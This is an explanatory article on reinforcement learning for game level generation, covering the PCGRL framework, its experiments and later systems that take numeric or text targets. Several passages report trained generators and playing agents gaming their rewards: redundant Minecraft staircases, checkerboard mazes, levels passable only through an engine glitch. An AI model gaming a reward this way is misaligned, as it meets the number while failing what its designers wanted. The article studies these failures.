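# Reinforcement learning for designing and testing games, and the risk of designs that exploit engine flaws

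## Levels, engines and learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Its best-known successes came in games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces them from agents that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen, through the Go program AlphaGo, to agents that competed in the real-time games StarCraft II and Dota 2. In each case, the agent learned to play an existing game. Researchers have since used the same methods to train agents that lay out levels, try out new rules, or look for faults in games that people have built.

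An agent that designs games needs a way to tell good designs from bad ones, and usually a running game to test them in. Either the evaluation or the game can have errors, and an agent that learns from the results will learn from those errors too.

### A small game to learn

In an invented level of a platform game, a side-view genre in which a character runs and jumps across obstacles, the runner starts at the left edge and finishes at a flag at the right edge. A locked gate five tiles high stands between them, and the runner can jump only three tiles. The key is on a ledge back near the start, on the far side of a spike pit. A beetle patrols the ground in front of the gate, and a runner who lands on it bounces. The designer wants the player to reach the gate, see that there is no way over, go back across the spikes for the key, and only then pass through.

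In reinforcement learning, the *state* of this game is everything at one instant that affects what happens next: the runner's position and speed, the beetle's position, and whether the runner holds the key. An *action* is one of the agent's possible moves: running left, running right, jumping or waiting. After each action, the game moves to a new state and returns a number called the *reward*. Suppose the programmer sets the reward at 100 for touching the flag, −50 for landing on the spikes, and −1 for every step. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the runner touches the flag, dies or uses up 500 steps. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. When the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the game is a Markov decision process.

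The agent's goal is the policy with the highest expected return. The return of an episode is the sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less than early ones. With γ = 1 the sums are easy. An 80-step trip by way of the key returns 100 − 80 = 20. A death in the spikes on step 15 returns −65, and an episode of aimless wandering returns −500.

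Training starts from a policy that is close to random. In one common family of algorithms, the agent plays many episodes, and the algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the return the agent usually gets from that state. It then makes actions that did better than usual more probable and the others less probable. Most games have too many states to list the action probabilities for each one, so a neural network computes them from the state, and training adjusts the network's weights.

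The programmer meant those invented rewards to make the agent run quickly to the flag, but the agent receives only the rewards. Until it has touched the flag, it gets −500 for wandering and −65 for a quick death, so it may well learn first to run into the spikes.

### Where levels come from

Procedural content generation is the creation of game content by algorithm. In *Search-based Procedural Content Generation* (2011), Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues define content as everything that affects play, including levels, quests, weapons and rules, but excluding the game engine and the behaviour of computer-controlled characters. The practice is much older than the research. Farrokhi Maleki and Zhao, in *Procedural Content Generation in Games* (2024), cite dungeon games such as *Beneath Apple Manor* (1978) and *Rogue* (1980). One early motive was to save memory. The space-trading game *Elite*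 (1984) fitted hundreds of star systems into a few tens of kilobytes by storing each planet as a few numbers and expanding them when the player needed them.

A level generator is any program or trained policy that produces playable spaces. Unlike a picture generator, it must produce something that works as well as looks right. Togelius and colleagues point out that players have to get through a level to go on with the game, so one impassable dungeon stops them. Some other content, such as random weapons, can fail harmlessly, because a player who finds a useless one can drop it and pick up another.

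The traditional way to generate levels is with a recipe that a programmer writes by hand. *Artificial Intelligence and Games* (Yannakakis and Togelius, 2025) describes one for caves. It starts with a grid of, say, 50 by 50 floor cells and turns about half of them to rock at random. It then goes over the grid four times, each time making a cell rock if at least five of its neighbours are rock, and floor if not. This produces convincing caverns quickly enough to generate them while someone is playing. The recipe has no step that checks the cave's quality, so the programmer has to choose steps that cannot go badly wrong or else fix the result, in this case by digging tunnels to join each cave to its neighbours.

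Search works on finished levels instead, usually with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm might start with a hundred versions of the gate level and grade each one. It then replaces the worst with slightly altered copies of the best, and repeats this for many generations. The grade has to be one or more numbers, because a pass or fail wouldn't show which failing levels were closest to passing. Some of the search systems that Togelius and colleagues surveyed ran for days and others for under a second, and none was guaranteed to find a good enough level. A related method uses a constraint solver, a program that takes a list of conditions, such as "exactly one flag" and "a path from start to key", and looks for arrangements that satisfy all of them at once.

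A generator can also learn from levels that people have made. *Procedural Content Generation via Machine Learning (PCGML)* (Summerville, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple case in which researchers cut the levels of *Super Mario Bros.* into vertical slices and counted which slices follow which. Choosing each new slice without considering the previous ones produced an essentially random jumble. Considering the previous slice produced barely playable levels, and considering the previous two or three produced well-shaped ones. Large language models that write levels as text work on a similar principle, but are newer and much larger.

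The approach appeals to designers because they can supply examples of the levels they want instead of writing code. However, a generated level can resemble the examples and still be impossible to complete. Farrokhi Maleki and Zhao found that work with generative adversarial networks, a kind of neural network best known for making images, treated levels as images during training and ignored the constraints that make a level valid.

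Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues (2020), in *PCGRL*, proposed using reinforcement learning to train an agent that designs levels. The agent edits a level a little at a time and gets a reward for each change that brings the level closer to a stated goal. The unfinished level is the state, and the edits are the actions. Training produces a policy that makes levels, whereas a search produces the levels themselves, so the heavy computation happens once, in advance, and each new level then takes little computation. The agent also needs no collection of existing levels, which is a considerable advantage for a new game that has none yet. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026) also notes the advantage of not needing existing levels.

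Summerville and colleagues observe that learning from examples spares experts the complicated job of coding their design knowledge and intentions. But reinforcement learning requires this work, because the reward has to include whatever the designer wants the agent to take into account.

### The rules, the engine and the evaluator

In the gate level, the designer intends a jump to start from the ground. This rule may be in a document, or it may have seemed too obvious to write down. Players interact with the engine, the software that runs the game's rules, physics and collisions, so they can also encounter behaviour its developers did not intend.

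Suppose that on every frame the engine moves the runner by the current speed, without looking for obstacles, and then pushes the runner back out of any wall it has ended up inside. When the player presses jump, the engine starts the jump only if it finds a block under the runner's feet. Each piece of code is sensible alone, but a runner who hits the gate at speed sinks slightly into it for a frame, and during that frame the engine finds a block of the gate under the runner's foot. If the player presses jump then, the runner jumps again in mid-air, off the side of the gate, and clears it. *Super Mario Bros.* has this kind of glitch, and Forward, Limmer and colleagues (2024), in *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*, trace it to the order in which the game handles jumping and movement.

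The evaluator turns a design into a score. Togelius and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A direct evaluator computes the score from the level's features, such as the number of gaps or the distance from start to flag. A simulation-based evaluator has a program play the level and scores what happened. An interactive evaluator scores the level from people's play, using either their answers to questions or what they do. The program in a simulation-based evaluator is a solver, a search program or trained agent that plays a generated level to see whether, and how well, it can finish. The same trained agent may be a player in one project and part of an evaluator in another, depending on how people use its output.

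These evaluators can disagree about the gate level even when they all work correctly. A formula that measures distances on the map doesn't run the engine, so the mid-air jump doesn't affect its score. A solver that plays in the engine can use the jump, and its score will then reflect it. A solver that plays in a simplified copy of the game, which is often faster, may miss the jump or find tricks that exist only in the copy. Human players might take weeks to discover the jump and then use it constantly. Togelius and colleagues call the design of an evaluator "ill-posed" because someone must first decide what to optimise and then express it as a number, and fun is usually lost in the process.

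### Bugs, exploits and bad levels

A bug is software behaviour that departs from its specification or from what its developers intended, such as the mid-air jump off the gate. *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* (Butt, Sherin and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar definition, taken from an international software standard, and treats "fault" and "defect" as synonyms for "bug". An engine flaw is a bug in the engine.

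An exploit is a repeatable way to gain an advantage that a game's designers did not want players to have. For example, a player who has mastered the mid-air jump skips the key on every run and saves fifty steps.

An unintended solution is a way to complete a level that its designer did not foresee, whether or not a fault in the code makes it possible. In the gate level, a runner who bounces off the beetle at the right moment might rise high enough to clear the gate, even though every rule works as its author intended.

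A degenerate level scores well with the evaluator but is impossible, trivial, repetitive or pointless for a person to play. If the evaluator only counts the steps to the flag, a generator can remove the gate, the key and the beetle and fold one flat corridor back and forth until the walk takes 400 steps.

The terms overlap, and which one applies often depends on what the designer intended. Using the mid-air jump to get over the gate is both an exploit and an unintended solution, and it relies on a bug. The beetle bounce involves no bug, and whether it counts as an exploit depends on the designer, who may be delighted with it. Real games have many such cases. Of the 237 known glitches in four Super Mario games that Forward and colleagues classified, they labelled 14 "correct but surprising", meaning that the game probably behaved correctly but the result was odd. They attributed another 20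 to badly placed boundaries, which they regard as errors in the levels rather than in the game. They worked from the games' visible behaviour, without the source code, and concede that they cannot know whether a given glitch was intended, which is hard to establish for old commercial games.

Degenerate levels also differ from merely bad ones in that they receive high scores. Butt and colleagues list "too easy", "too hard" and "unwinnable" among the faults that players encounter, and a degenerate level will often have one of them. But if a generator produces an unwinnable level and the evaluator gives it a low score, the system is working and will discard the level.

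### Three relations of exploitation

*A playing agent exploits the game* when it earns reward by a route that the game's designers did not want to allow. Only the agent's behaviour changes, not the level or the engine. In the gate level, the route through the key takes 80 steps and returns 20, while the mid-air jump reaches the flag in 30 steps and returns 70. An agent that finds the jump by chance often enough will learn to prefer it, because the reward contains nothing about keys. The engine need not be hand-written code. Luo and colleagues note that a policy can also exploit errors in a learned simulator, a neural network trained to predict how a game will respond.

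*A designing agent exploits its evaluator* when it earns high scores with levels that fail the design intent. The design intent is what the people making the game want players to be able to do and experience, including what they never wrote down. The folded corridor, for example, can score well even if the engine has no flaws and the solver plays well, because the evaluator counts steps and a route with many steps isn't necessarily the interesting one the designers want.

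*A designing agent builds on an engine flaw* when it makes levels that work only because the engine departs from its own rules. For example, the agent might produce a level with a solid wall five tiles high and no gate, key or beetle. A solver playing in the engine crosses the wall with the mid-air jump, so the evaluator records that the level can be finished. A player who does not know the trick gets stuck at the wall. Repairing the collision code would make this level impossible to finish, but it would leave the folded corridor as long and dull as before.

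One level can involve more than one of these relations. For example, the solver at the wall is a playing agent that exploits the game, and its success earns the designing agent an undeserved score for the level.

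## Level design as a reinforcement learning problem

Khalifa and colleagues introduced a level-editing framework called PCGRL, short for procedural content generation via reinforcement learning. To their knowledge, they were the first to use reinforcement learning to generate levels. Most later work on trained level designers builds on PCGRL or uses it for comparison.

### One edit at a time

PCGRL stores a level as a grid of whole numbers, each standing for a kind of tile, such as floor, wall or key. An episode begins with a grid of random tiles. At each step the agent may change one tile, and the framework compares the level before and after, rewarding the agent if the level has moved closer to the goal and penalizing it if the level has moved further away. For example, if the goal requires exactly one player character, adding a player to a level that has none earns a reward, and adding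 a second one brings a penalty. The episode ends when the level meets the goal or the agent reaches its limit on changes or steps.

The code separates everything specific to one game (the tile types, the goal, the reward) from what Khalifa and colleagues call the *representation*, which determines what the agent observes and which edits it can make. They tried three representations. The last column of the table gives the number of possible actions on a 14-by-14 map with two kinds of tile.

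| Representation | What the agent observes | What it can do in one step | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The grid, and one cell that the framework has picked | Leave that cell alone, or set it to any tile | 3 |
| Turtle | The grid, and the cell where the agent now stands | Move one cell up, down, left or right, or set the current cell to any tile | 6 |
| Wide | The grid | Choose any cell and set it to any tile | 392 |

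During training, the narrow representation selects cells at random so that the network cannot learn to rely on a fixed order. The framework gives the narrow and turtle agents their location by shifting the map so that the current cell is at the centre of a grid twice as wide as the map.

### Three edits and their rewards

Khalifa and colleagues describe their reward only in words. Earle, Edwards and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Controllable Content Generators*, give a formula for a later version, in which a user can set targets for the finished level:

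rₜ = lₜ₋₁ − lₜ

Here lₜ is the total distance between the level's measurements after edit t and their targets. The reward is therefore the distance before the edit minus the distance after it.

As an invented example, consider a maze of four by four cells, with `#` for wall and `.` for floor. The designer's two targets are that all the floor is connected and that the shortest route between the two farthest-apart floor cells is nine steps.

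```
start      edit 1     edit 2     edit 3
. . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
# # # #    # . # #    # . # .    # # # .
. . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. # # .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # .
```

| | Separate areas | Longest shortest route | Distance from targets | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 | |
| Edit 1: open a gap near the left | 1 | 7 | 0 + 2 = 2 | +3 |
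| Edit 2: open a gap on the right | 1 | 6 | 0 + 3 = 3 | −1 |
| Edit 3: close the first gap | 1 | 9 | 0 + 0 = 0 | +3 |

The first edit joins the two halves of the maze. The second creates a shortcut, so the agent loses a point. Closing the first gap then forces the path from the top left corner to the bottom left to go around the right-hand side, which takes nine steps, and the episode ends.

A wide agent could make these edits in three actions. A turtle agent standing at the first gap would need seven, because it has to walk two cells to the right and two back, moves that earn no reward. A better designer would have opened the right-hand gap first and finished in one edit, with a reward of 5, the same total as the three edits. Without discounting, the rewards of an episode always add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, because the intermediate distances cancel out.

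### Why the agent may change only a fifth of the map

This cancellation explains why any such designer risks building the same level every time. The agent doesn't control the starting level, so it can raise its return only by finishing on a better level. If it can overwrite the entire map, the best level it can reach is the same from every start, and a perfectly trained agent will always build it. In a maze whose goal is the longest possible route, that level is a corridor that zigzags across the whole map. Earle and colleagues put its length at 112 on a 14-by-14 board.

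A playing agent can succeed by always taking the best route, but a level generator has to produce different levels. If it always made the same level, even the best one, developers could save that level in a file and wouldn't need the generator. Khalifa and colleagues describe such a generator as memorising a handful of optimal maps instead of learning to design.

Khalifa and colleagues addressed this by ending a training episode once the agent had changed 20% of the map. On a 14-by-14 grid that is 39 tiles out of 196, so at least four fifths of the finished level comes from the random start, and different starts have to lead to different levels. (On the small maze above, the limit would be three changes, which is just enough.) They compare the limit to the discount factor, since an agent with few changes left has reason to take quick gains. But some starting maps are too poor to fix within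 the limit, so they relaxed it when they used the trained agents to generate levels.

### The experiments of 2020

Khalifa and colleagues set three tasks:

- *Binary* uses only wall and floor. The agent must connect all the floor and make the longest shortest route at least 20 tiles longer than it was at the start.
- *Zelda* is a simplified dungeon from *The Legend of Zelda*. It needs exactly one player, one key and one door, a route by way of the key to the door of at least 16 steps, and enemies that do not start too close to the player.
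- *Sokoban* is a Japanese puzzle in which the player pushes crates onto marked targets. The level needs one player, equal numbers of crates and targets, all within reach, and a solution of at least 18 steps.

They trained the agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm of the kind described earlier that also limits how much the policy can change in one update. Each training run lasted 100 million steps. They trained three models for each pairing of task and representation, 27 in all, and then had each model rework 40 random maps.

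An agent that edited at random never met any of the goals. The trained agents did well on Binary under all three representations when they were allowed enough changes. They seldom had to change more than 40% of the tiles to make a successful level, and even with no limit they changed only 16% to 39% on average, depending on the task and the representation. Training with a limit had therefore taught them to work with the map they were given. On Zelda, the narrow agents made mostly sound levels but struggled to lengthen the route beyond 16 steps. Khalifa and colleagues suspected that they struggled because a narrow agent has to wait for the right cell to come up.

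The representations also led to different styles, although all three used the same reward and it did not specify a style. On Binary, the wide agents stayed closest to the original pattern because they could put each change exactly where it was needed. The turtle agents tended to work around the map in a spiral. The narrow agents made many small, suboptimal changes, and their mazes varied the most.

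### A solver that gives up early

Sokoban gave the weakest results. With no limit on changes, 86.7% of the narrow agents' levels, 88.3% of the turtle agents' and 67.5% of the wide agents' were solvable. But few levels met the goal, because most took fewer than 18 steps to solve.

It is hard to tell from the map alone whether a Sokoban level can be solved. The player can push crates but not pull them, so a crate in a corner is stuck there. As *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) explains, moving a crate also changes where the player can walk, and crates pushed in the wrong order can block each other. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) found that most randomly sampled Sokoban levels were impossible, since a single unreachable crate or storage location makes a level unsolvable.

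PCGRL therefore needed a solver. Once a level had the right pieces in reachable places, a tree search tried to solve it, but only to a limited depth. Khalifa and colleagues say that it could solve only simple levels, a limitation they accepted to keep training short. The computation needed for a full search grows quickly because the search has to track the player's cell and every cell that holds a crate. Five crates on 40 floor cells allow up to 23 million such arrangements, and a training run can require a new check of whether the level is solvable after any of its 100 million steps.

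A solver with a depth limit returns the same result for an impossible level as for one whose solution is too deep to find. An agent that built a clever puzzle beyond that limit would therefore earn no more than it would for a broken one, while an easy puzzle would earn a reward every time. Training then favours levels that are easy for this solver. This is a mild case of a designer fitting its evaluator's limits instead of the design intent, because the engine worked correctly and the levels were playable.

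It is less certain how much of the levels' easiness came from the solver. Khalifa and colleagues thought that longer training and a stronger solver would both help, and noted that their models were still improving after 100 million frames. They didn't vary the solver or the length of training, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

Newer systems have the same difficulty. The Sokoban generator in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes candidate levels by random sampling, caps the number of states that its solver may examine, and discards every level not solved within the cap, including any good ones that are merely too hard. Each level it keeps has a verified solution. The cap only wastes some levels there, but in PCGRL the solver's results also train the generator, so a weak solver changes what the generator makes later. The standard Sokoban task in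 *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (2025), a set of shared test problems for generators, is less demanding than the 2020 goal. It requires a map of five by five tiles that a search agent can solve in at least 10 moves.

### Into three dimensions

Researchers now use the 2020 models mainly as a baseline. The models were small networks working on small two-dimensional maps, and later researchers have changed nearly every part of the set-up.

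In *Learning Controllable 3D Level Generators*, Jiang, Earle and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the block-building game *Minecraft*. Their agents built mazes and dungeons in a space seven blocks long, wide and high. A route through the space has to allow for gravity and the player's height. To climb one block, for instance, the player needs a solid block to stand on, two empty blocks above it, and an extra empty block overhead before stepping up. In one task, the program placed two doors at random on the outer walls, and the agent had to connect them by as long a path as possible. It succeeded for a wide variety of door positions but became less reliable as the height difference between the doors grew.

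These agents could make unlimited changes, and they started from an empty space instead of a random one. In the task without doors, the trained agent built nearly the same maze in every episode, as expected from the argument about optimal levels, although the maze was far from optimal. Random doors forced some variety, but the agent kept building a large central staircase, with small changes to suit the doors.

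The agents also built staircases because the route-finding program counted each step up or down as a path length of three, so stairs added a lot of length in little space. Some levels had rows of stairs that went up one block and straight down again. Jiang and colleagues call these stairs "redundant". The stairs are a clear example of a designing agent exploiting its evaluator, because the program measured the route correctly by its own rules, but a player would find the extra length pointless hopping.

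### Longer training and larger maps

Training was slow, partly because the framework had to measure routes across the whole map repeatedly. In *Scaling, Control and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Level Generators*, Earle, Jiang and Togelius (2024) rewrote PCGRL to run both the maps and the learning on a graphics processor. On the Binary task, the old version levelled off at about 520 steps a second however many maps it ran in parallel, while the new one reached almost 9,000 with 600 maps. This made it practical to train for a billion steps, up from around 200 million in earlier work.

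They used the extra speed to test whether a generator trained on 16-by-16 maps could design larger ones. They also froze the player and the door in random places, which gives a human designer some control and makes a memorised level less useful. The result depended heavily on how much of the map the agent could see. On 16-by-16 mazes, agents that saw the whole map earned an average reward of 51, while agents that saw only the surrounding 8-by-8 cells earned 22. On 32-by-32 maps, the agents with the smaller view did better, earning 59 against −15.

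The paper attributes the advantage of small windows on larger maps to what the agent has to learn. An agent with a full view can use the map's edges to work out exactly where it is and reproduce a memorized level, which fails on a larger map because the edges are in different places. An agent with a small window has to learn local building patterns, which still work on larger maps. The paper states this advantage as a general rule, which is slightly too strong. In one of its dungeon experiments, a 15-by-15 window scored 498 on the large maps and the full view scored 493, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs.

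### Several designers on one map

If agents can design a level by following local rules, several can share the work. In *Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Earle, Jiang and colleagues (2025) put up to three turtle agents on the same map. The agents used the same policy, and each observed only a small patch around itself. They acted at the same time, and the program measured the level once after their combined edits and gave them all the same reward.

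When each agent had the same number of steps, teams with more agents earned higher rewards. On 16-by-16 mazes, the average reward rose from 46 with one agent to 63 with three. It rose from 66 to 100 on dungeons of that size, and from 214 to 364 on dungeons twice as wide. But three agents can make three times as many edits, so the researchers also tested a single agent with three times as many steps. The team's advantage then disappeared on 16-by-16 mazes (44 for three agents, 45 for one). It remained large on unfamiliar maps, in this case rectangular mazes of random shape up to 32 cells wide (42 for three agents, 16 for one). It also held when the single agent received its rewards as rarely as the team did.

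Training is faster with three agents because the program measures the level less often. It needs a third as many route calculations for the same number of edits, and those calculations take up most of the running time. However, the same paper found that a single agent learned about equally well when the program measured the level only once every ten steps. A developer who only wants faster training could therefore get much of the saving without adding agents. Even on a graphics processor, training a capable generator took several hours.

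### Successors in 2026

Platform games are harder for PCGRL than mazes because whether a player can cross a gap depends on the arc of a jump as well as on which tiles are empty. *PCGRL for Complex Platformers* (Wu, 2026) addresses this with a physics simulator and a search program that looks for a sequence of runs and jumps from start to goal. The simulator's settings let the character rise a little under three tiles. The program marks every cell that the character's body passes through, and the agent observes these marks as an extra layer of the map, which shows it the cells it must keep clear.

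A random edit almost never completes a route across a wide level, so Wu also rewards the agent each time an edit makes a new vertical strip of the level reachable. Training begins with part of the level already built. The program removes half of this prebuilt part once 80% of the last 100 levels were solvable and the agent had got far enough across the map, and removes the rest at a later threshold. On maps of 15 by 12 tiles, both this system and the 2020 method learned to make playable levels. As the maps grew to 25 by 16, the 2020 method's success rate fell, while Wu's agent recovered after each stage and reached high rates. Without the rewards for partial progress, training failed in the later stages. Wu does not run the same test on the extra map layer, so its share of the improvement is unclear.

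The final stage starts from an empty map, without a limit like the one used in 2020, and the levels were again too similar. When the trained agent always took its most probable action, it built monotonous staircases, which Wu calls the path of least resistance for a character whose jumps are all alike. Choosing actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, and then discarding any level that the search program could not finish, gave more varied levels. However, this brings back some of the computation at generation time that a trained generator was supposed to avoid.

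Another weakness of PCGRL is that a reward for playability does not encourage tidy levels. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* tried the plain method on *Lode Runner*, a 1983 game of ladders, ropes and gold in which the player can dig through brick. About 15% of the levels were playable, and they looked like noise. The researchers then combined PCGRL with Wave Function Collapse, an algorithm that collects small patterns of tiles from example levels and records which patterns may sit next to each other. The agent could choose only patterns that fitted their neighbours. Wave Function Collapse alone made tidy levels, but fewer than 2% were playable. The best version of the combined method made levels that were tidy and mostly playable. It needed one to three existing levels to learn from, so it lost part of PCGRL's original advantage.

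The researchers count a *Lode Runner* level as playable if a simulated player can reach all the gold. To keep the check fast, this player cannot dig and ignores enemies, and only 22.67% of the game's original levels pass. Like the shallow Sokoban solver, this simplification affects what the generator learns. The researchers expect their agent to avoid any pattern that requires digging, the game's most distinctive move.

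## Telling a generator what the designer wants

A designer's wishes affect a trained generator only after someone has put them in a form a program can use. In the gate level, the designer wants the player to find the gate first and then turn back for the key. Another person would understand this at once, but a generator needs it as measurements, fixed tiles, code, example levels or a person's verdict on each edit, and each of these leaves out part of what the designer wants.

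### Targets and frozen tiles

The simplest method is to list some measurements and the values they should have. Jiang and colleagues used this list for their *Minecraft* dungeons:

| Measurement | Target | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps along the route | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Treasure chests | 1 | 3 |
| Enemies | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Distance from the entrance to the nearest enemy | 5 or more | 2 |
| Length of the route from entrance to chest to exit | As long as possible | 1 |

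The program multiplies each value's distance from its target by its weight and adds up the results. If the target is a range, any value inside it counts as on target. The weights therefore determine which parts of the design the agent will give up for others. Dropping from two jumps to one loses a point and lengthening the route by two steps gains two, so an agent that can swap a jump for two steps gains a point overall. A designer who considers the jumps essential may not realise this until the finished dungeons have too few of them.

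The agent cannot violate a constraint to gain reward elsewhere. With the frozen tiles that Earle, Jiang and Togelius introduced, for example, a designer can fix the most important parts of a level and let the agent build around them. If the designer of the gate level required only one key, one gate and an 80-step route, the agent could put the key directly in the runner's path, where the player never has to turn back. Freezing the key on its ledge would prevent this. But the agent could still put a block beside the gate for the runner to jump from, which would make the key unnecessary. The designer would discover this only by playing the level or adding a check for routes that skip the key. Earle and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be little used in level design partly because good rewards are hard to design.

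### Generators that take targets as input

With fixed targets, a designer who wants a longer route has to change the reward and train the generator again. In 2021, Earle and colleagues trained generators that receive the targets as an input instead. Each training episode has new targets. For every measurement, the agent observes whether the value should rise, fall or stay where it is. The reward is the one from the maze example, lₜ₋₁ − lₜ. In the weighted form that Jiang and colleagues used, the distance from the targets after edit t is

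lₜ = w₁|g₁ − m₁| + w₂|g₂ − m₂| + …

where each g is a target, each m is the level's current measurement and each w is a weight.

Suppose a designer asks for a route of 20 steps and 3 enemies, in a dungeon where enemies block the corridors. The unfinished level has a route of 14 steps and 6 enemies. With both weights at 1, its distance from the request is 6 + 3 = 9. The agent then replaces an enemy with floor, which leaves 5 enemies but opens a shortcut that cuts the route to 12 steps. The distance is now 8 + 2 = 10, so the agent loses a point. With a weight of 5 on enemies, the same edit would reduce the distance from 6 + 15 = 21 to 8 + 10 = 18 and earn the agent 3 points.

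A designer can give a trained generator any target, but the generator does not always reach it. The maze generators of 2021 controlled the longest routes less well. In *Minecraft*, Jiang and colleagues' generator produced longer routes as the requested length rose to about 25, but route length then levelled off. Their attempt to control the number of jumps failed. These failures are easy to catch because the program that computes the reward can also measure the finished level.

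A problem is harder to notice when a level meets its numerical target in a way the designer didn't intend. When Earle and colleagues asked for many separate areas, the maze generator made checkerboards, in which each floor cell is an area by itself. When they asked for a large population in the city-building game *SimCity*, the generator packed homes around a single power plant and put disconnected pieces of road next to them, with no shops or industry. In a theme-park game, it made visitors happy by clustering food and drink stalls at the entrance, and unhappy by building popular rides that made them vomit.

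A designer who asks for forty areas probably wants rooms, but the measurement doesn't include a minimum size for an area. Because the score is perfect, someone has to look at the map to see the problem.

### Instructions in words

*IPCGRL* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator that takes a sentence instead of numbers. The language model BERT converts the sentence into a long list of numbers. A small network then compresses this list, keeping what matters for the levels, and the generator receives the result along with the map. Each map is a 16 by 16 grid of floor, wall and bat tiles. An instruction can be about the number of separate areas, walls or bats, the length of the longest route, or the side of the map where the bats gather.

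The reward doesn't use the sentence at all. The researchers gave each phrase a number and rewarded the generator for approaching it. "A few bats" means 10 bats, for example, and an "overcrowded block area" means 160 walls. They then scored agreement with the instruction as progress towards the same number:

progress = 1 − |target − final value| / |target − starting value|

If the target is 20 and the level starts at 10, progress is 50% whether it goes to 15 or overshoots to 25.

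By this measure, the compressing network improved control by 21.4% on average over BERT alone. The absolute results were modest. In one test on route-length instructions, the generator made 34% progress, against 22% for random edits. On instructions about the number of bats, which it had not trained on, the same generator made 16% progress, against 45% for random edits.

A designer may want two things at once. In *Multi-Objective Instruction-Aware Representation Learning in Procedural Content Generation Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) separated which features a sentence mentions from how much of each it asks for. On sentences with two requests, this raised average progress by 13.2% over the earlier system. Some requests still conflicted. When a sentence specified both the route length and which side the bats should be on, progress was 81% on the bats and 25% on the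 route. Kim and colleagues suggest that unequal rewards push learning towards the easier goal.

The mapping from words to numbers is also rather arbitrary. In Kim and colleagues' examples, a "moderate", an "extended" and a "significant" path all have a target of 60, while "several" bats means 70 and "a substantial number of monsters" means 50. A designer who disagrees with these numbers will get the wrong level, and it will still be scored automatically as a success. No phrase in the five categories can express that the player must turn back for a key.

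*Human-Aligned Procedural Level Generation Reinforcement Learning via Text-Level-Sketch Shared Representation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes VIPCGRL, a system that learned from about 5,000 levels that four level designers had made to written instructions. The generator earned an extra reward when an edit made its level more similar to a designer's level for the same instruction, as measured by a trained network. Twenty-six people rated how well levels matched their text on a scale of 1 to 7, and VIPCGRL averaged 4.25 against 3.41 for IPCGRL. VIPCGRL scored lower on the automatic progress measure, at 0.84 against 0.87, but the difference was not statistically significant.

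People saw an improvement that did not show up in the automatic score, possibly because the instructions included phrases such as "a few large regions", while the reward for regions depends only on their number. The designers' levels could teach the generator what "large" looks like. Examples can convey preferences that nobody wrote down, but these are the preferences of four people, and a rating of 4.25 is barely above the middle of the scale.

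Generators trained without reinforcement learning also need a way to score how well their output matches the designer's request. Luo and colleagues describe MarioGPT, a language model further trained on 37 *Super Mario* levels. A search program solved 88.4% of 250 generated levels within five attempts each. A separate test of 1,000 samples measured whether the levels had the pipes, enemies, blocks and elevation specified in the prompt, which is useful because a playable level may have none of them. *Multiverse* (2026) notes that people use different words for similar structures in different games, which is a further problem for generators that cover several games. Order and purpose also seem harder to get right than objects. In *Spec2Game* (2026), a test of whole games against written requirements, language models did well on a game's elements but much worse on its rules and goals.

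### Rewards written by a language model

A designer could also describe a level in a few sentences and leave the reward function to a language model. Baek, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PCGRLLM*, built a system that does this in rounds:

1. The language model reads a short story and writes a reward function in Python.
2. An agent making random edits tries out the function for one episode. The language model reads the average and spread of the rewards and adjusts the weights. It does this five times.
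3. A generator trains on the reward for 50 million steps.
4. The language model examines the finished levels, picks one problem and proposes a change to the reward. The next round starts from there.

The researchers ran six rounds for each of four stories, in a 16-by-16-tile dungeon with the player and a door at random positions. In the first story, the player has to meet a bat on the way to the key and then leave through the door. The second adds a scorpion. In the third, the key opens a door with treasure behind it, and in the fourth, a bat holds the key. For the first two stories, a checking program traced the route from the player to the key to the door and counted the required enemies within two tiles of that route. For the other two, it checked that the player could get the key and that the door separated the player from the treasure.

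With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a single attempt at the reward averaged 0.053 out of 1 at best. Adjusting the weights without looking at finished levels, as an earlier system did, reached at most 0.162. The full system averaged 0.281 when the model always revised its latest reward, and 0.353 when it could go back to the best earlier one. It averaged 0.420 when it could also consult two other high-scoring rewards. A reward written by people averaged 0.422, but the two got there very differently:

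| Story | Language model's reward | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bat on the way to the key | 0.071 | 1.000 |
| 2. Bat and scorpion | 0.249 | 0.369 |
| 3. Treasure behind the door | 0.873 | 0.007 |
| 4. Bat holds the key | 0.467 | 0.033 |
| Average, normalised across stories | 0.420 | 0.422 |

Baek and colleagues conclude that people are better at balancing several conditions and language models at spatial structure, but one set of human-written rewards is weak evidence for this. A score of 0.007 suggests that the reward for the third story left out something important, such as keeping the treasure behind the door, which a person could presumably add. The results also varied greatly across the five runs. With Llama 3.2, whose weights anyone can download, the best average was 0.598.

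The two more successful search strategies used the checking program's scores to decide which earlier reward to go back to. A designer with only a story would lack those scores, because they depend on someone having already written the intent as code. When the language model scored the levels itself, feedback made the results worse. The average fell from 0.261 to 0.050 with one strategy and from 0.125 to 0.069 with the other.

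Even the checker is ambiguous. Its formula counts only the enemies that a story requires, so an unwanted scorpion should not affect a level's score, but the paper's worked example lowers the score to 0.67 because of one.

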